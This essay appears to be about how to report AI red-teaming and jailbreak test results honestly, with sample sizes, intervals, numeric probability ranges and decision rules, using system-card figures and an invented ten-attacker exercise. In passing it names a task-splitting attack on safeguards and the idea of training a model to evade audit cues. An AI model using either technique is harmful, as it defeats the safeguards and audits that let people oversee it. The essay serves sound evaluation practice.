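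OpenAI's September system card for GPT-6 Astra summarises its red teaming mostly in words. It describes the model as "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on offline tests, internal and external attackers, new automated attacks and replays of old jailbreaks. In a separate account of the model's safeguards, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol, but does not give the number of requests alongside these figures.

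The improvement is large enough to be clear even with a small sample. If each percentage were as informative as 40 independent requests, the gap of 32.5 points would have a margin of error of about 18 points. Astra's refusal rate is less certain, with an interval of 79% to 97% if there were 40 requests and 91% to 92% if there were 4,000. The comparison would also favour Astra if OpenAI had chosen the jailbreaks because they beat Sol.

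In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI explains that it ran safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting available to users, since most use is at that level, and capability tests at the highest. Testing safety at the lowest setting is sensible for estimating ordinary harm, but an attacker can pick any setting, so the safety results don't give an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve at the others.

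Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, a model card from July, presents safety results from automated tests and states that they are not from human evaluation or red teaming, so readers won't mistake one kind of evidence for the other. It reports the scores as changes in percentage points from an earlier model, which are hard to interpret without the earlier model's scores. A two-point rise in harmful replies triples the rate if it started at 1% but barely changes it if it started at 40%.

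When developers publish such different figures, other people will compare them anyway. In a table of attack success rates for coding, VentureBeat put 4.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 next to 89% for GPT-5 and 5% for OpenAI's o1. The 89% came from outside companies' tests before OpenAI patched GPT-5, and the three figures come from different attacks. The article warns that its sources' methods make direct comparison difficult, but a reader who sees only the table would conclude that GPT-5 was almost 20 times as easy to attack as Claude Opus 4.5.

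### The ten-attacker result, written twice

A press release about the invented exercise could carry the headline "AI system stops 85% of attacks in expert test", which is arithmetically correct because 51 of 60 sessions failed. A critic could use the same data to write "Hacker breaks AI system every time", which is true of attacker A. Someone who read only one of these headlines couldn't infer the other result.

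The following version adds some invented details about recruitment, access and judging.

> Ten security researchers, recruited through a mailing list, each spent six one-hour sessions attacking version 1 of the system through its public chat window. They succeeded in 9 of 60 sessions (15%). For similar attackers, the average success rate is probably between 4% and 41% (approximate 95% interval, allowing for differences between attackers). One person succeeded in all six sessions, another in two, a third in one, and the other seven in none. The team fixed the number of sessions in advance and excluded none. Two people read every session and agreed on all the verdicts. The team did not test the attackers on a system known to be vulnerable, so the failure of seven attackers is only weak evidence of a strong defence. The results do not cover automated attacks, longer campaigns or later versions.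 The team is withholding the successful prompts until the developer has fixed the weakness.

Most people who pass the result on will shorten it, so the team should also write a short version: "One of ten attackers got in every time and seven never did; overall, 9 of 60 sessions succeeded." This version leaves out the interval, but the counts show how small the sample is, and the breakdown by attacker helps keep readers from mistaking the overall 15% success rate for the risk from a skilled attacker.

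### Uncertainty that no interval covers

The interval of 4% to 41% doesn't account for the possibility that real attackers are more skilled than these ten or have more time, or that the developer will change the system before release. The team has to judge these possibilities and should report its judgements separately from the interval. More trials would narrow the interval but wouldn't make the judgements more reliable, and a reader who knows more about real attackers may want to replace the team's judgements with their own.

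A judgement is easier to use if it includes a probability, the reasons for it and the name of whoever made it. For example, the team might write that it is "likely (60% to 80%) that people who attack this product are less skilled than our recruits, based on last year's abuse reports".

The number matters because people interpret words for probability very differently. In 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce it, asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed on the wording.

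Official definitions also differ. "Unlikely" means 0% to 33% in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, about 25% to 35% on the scale British intelligence analysts use, and 20% to 45% on the American one, so a 10% risk is "unlikely" only by the first definition.

A team that describes a probability in words should include the numeric range each time, as in "unlikely (10% to 20%)", and not rely on a table in an appendix. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked people to interpret sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Readers tended to place the probability terms closer to 50% than the panel intended, even when they had its definitions to hand. They came closer to the intended meaning when the range appeared in the sentence itself.

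Wording can also affect what readers decide. Teigen and Brun (1999) found that people were more willing to recommend a treatment when told there was "some possibility" it would help than when told this was "quite uncertain", although they took the two phrases to mean similar probabilities. Two red teams with the same belief may get different responses from the same regulator if one reports "some possibility of a jailbreak" and the other reports that "it is doubtful that a jailbreak exists".

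The problem grows when an argument combines several such words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that a severe and widespread form of hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" in its models. Two of the four supporting claims use "unlikely" and two use "somewhat unlikely". Suppose the four arguments were independent and each started from even odds. A reader who takes "unlikely" as 25% and "somewhat unlikely" as 40% would get a combined probability of 4.7%, while one who takes them as 10% and 25% would get 0.14%, more than 30 times lower. If the arguments share evidence or assumptions, neither reader should multiply the odds this way, so a report should also explain how far its arguments depend on each other.

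### What would change the conclusion

A conclusion is easier to trust if the team has named a result that would overturn it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds no such result named for a biology exercise in Anthropic's November system card. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and 14 of 16 said the same in another. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the company's next danger threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but asks what higher number would have led to the opposite conclusion. Readers can't work that out from the exact counts. The counts also record only what participants believed would have happened without the model, which nobody observed.

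Suppose the developer in the ten-attacker exercise expects 200 attackers a month, each with about six sessions, and can handle 50 successful ones. In the exercise, 3 of 10 attackers got in at least once, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 11% to 60% for the success rate. The table shows how many of the 200 would get in, depending on the true success rate for people like the recruits and on how real attackers compare with them.

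| Rate for people like the recruits | Real attackers half as successful | Equally successful | Half again as successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% (lower limit) | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| 30% (observed) | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| 60% (upper limit) | 60 | 120 | 180 |

The developer could release the system under four of the nine combinations and should hold it back under the other five. At the observed rate, the decision depends only on a judgement about real attackers, so studying past abuse may be more useful than running more sessions. If the developer could cope with 180 successful attackers, release would be reasonable in every case, so the uncertainty wouldn't matter to this decision. The corners of the table combine two extreme assumptions, so they are less plausible than the middle.

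The team can then commit to a test that would change its advice. If real attackers resemble the recruits, the developer needs the attackers' success rate to be below 25%. The team could promise to recommend release of a repaired version if none of 11 new attackers gets in within six sessions, because the 95% upper bound would then be 24%. But a good system, one that only 5% of attackers can beat, would pass this test just 57% of the time. Recruiting 18 attackers and allowing one to succeed gives the same protection against recommending a bad system, and the good system would pass 77% of the time. The team has to pick one rule beforehand, since trying both would give a bad system two chances to pass.

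### Objections to detailed reports

Detailed reports can help attackers by revealing which system is easiest to break, which safeguard is weakest and that success is possible. Developers can misuse details too. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) points out that a developer who knows which cues an audit will probe can train a model to escape detection without fixing the underlying behaviour.

Almost nothing in the minimum report requires that kind of detail. An attacker learns little from knowing that seven people failed or that two people judged each session. The team can leave out the prompts and exact goals, and wait for a fix before publishing costs or naming the weak safeguard. For the most dangerous harms, even the number of successes might encourage further attempts, so the team can deposit that number confidentially too.

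A company that may withhold anything on safety grounds can also withhold whatever is embarrassing. *The Evaluation Differential* describes developers' disclosures as strategic acts by companies whose internal evidence outsiders can't fully see. The report should therefore state what kind of material is missing and who has checked it.

Another objection is that numbers make weak evidence look precise. This is a good reason to avoid writing "15.0%" after 60 sessions or reporting a 73% probability that came from a discussion among colleagues, but not to replace the number with a word. "Rarely succeeds" is no more accurate than "9 of 60", and readers can't tell from it how much evidence there is. Teams may fear that admitting uncertainty will make them less credible, but van der Bles and colleagues found in 2020 that giving a numerical range reduced people's trust only slightly, and less than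 a vague verbal warning did.

A qualitative report is sometimes still better than a rate. If the team was only looking for a weakness and found a serious one, it should explain what the weakness allows, who could use it and whether others have reproduced it. A description is also more useful when all the runs share a fault, or when one expert has tried one system. In the Trajectory Labs test, the most useful finding was that attackers could divide a forbidden task into permitted pieces and have a weaker model assemble them. A developer can act on that finding without knowing how often the attack works.
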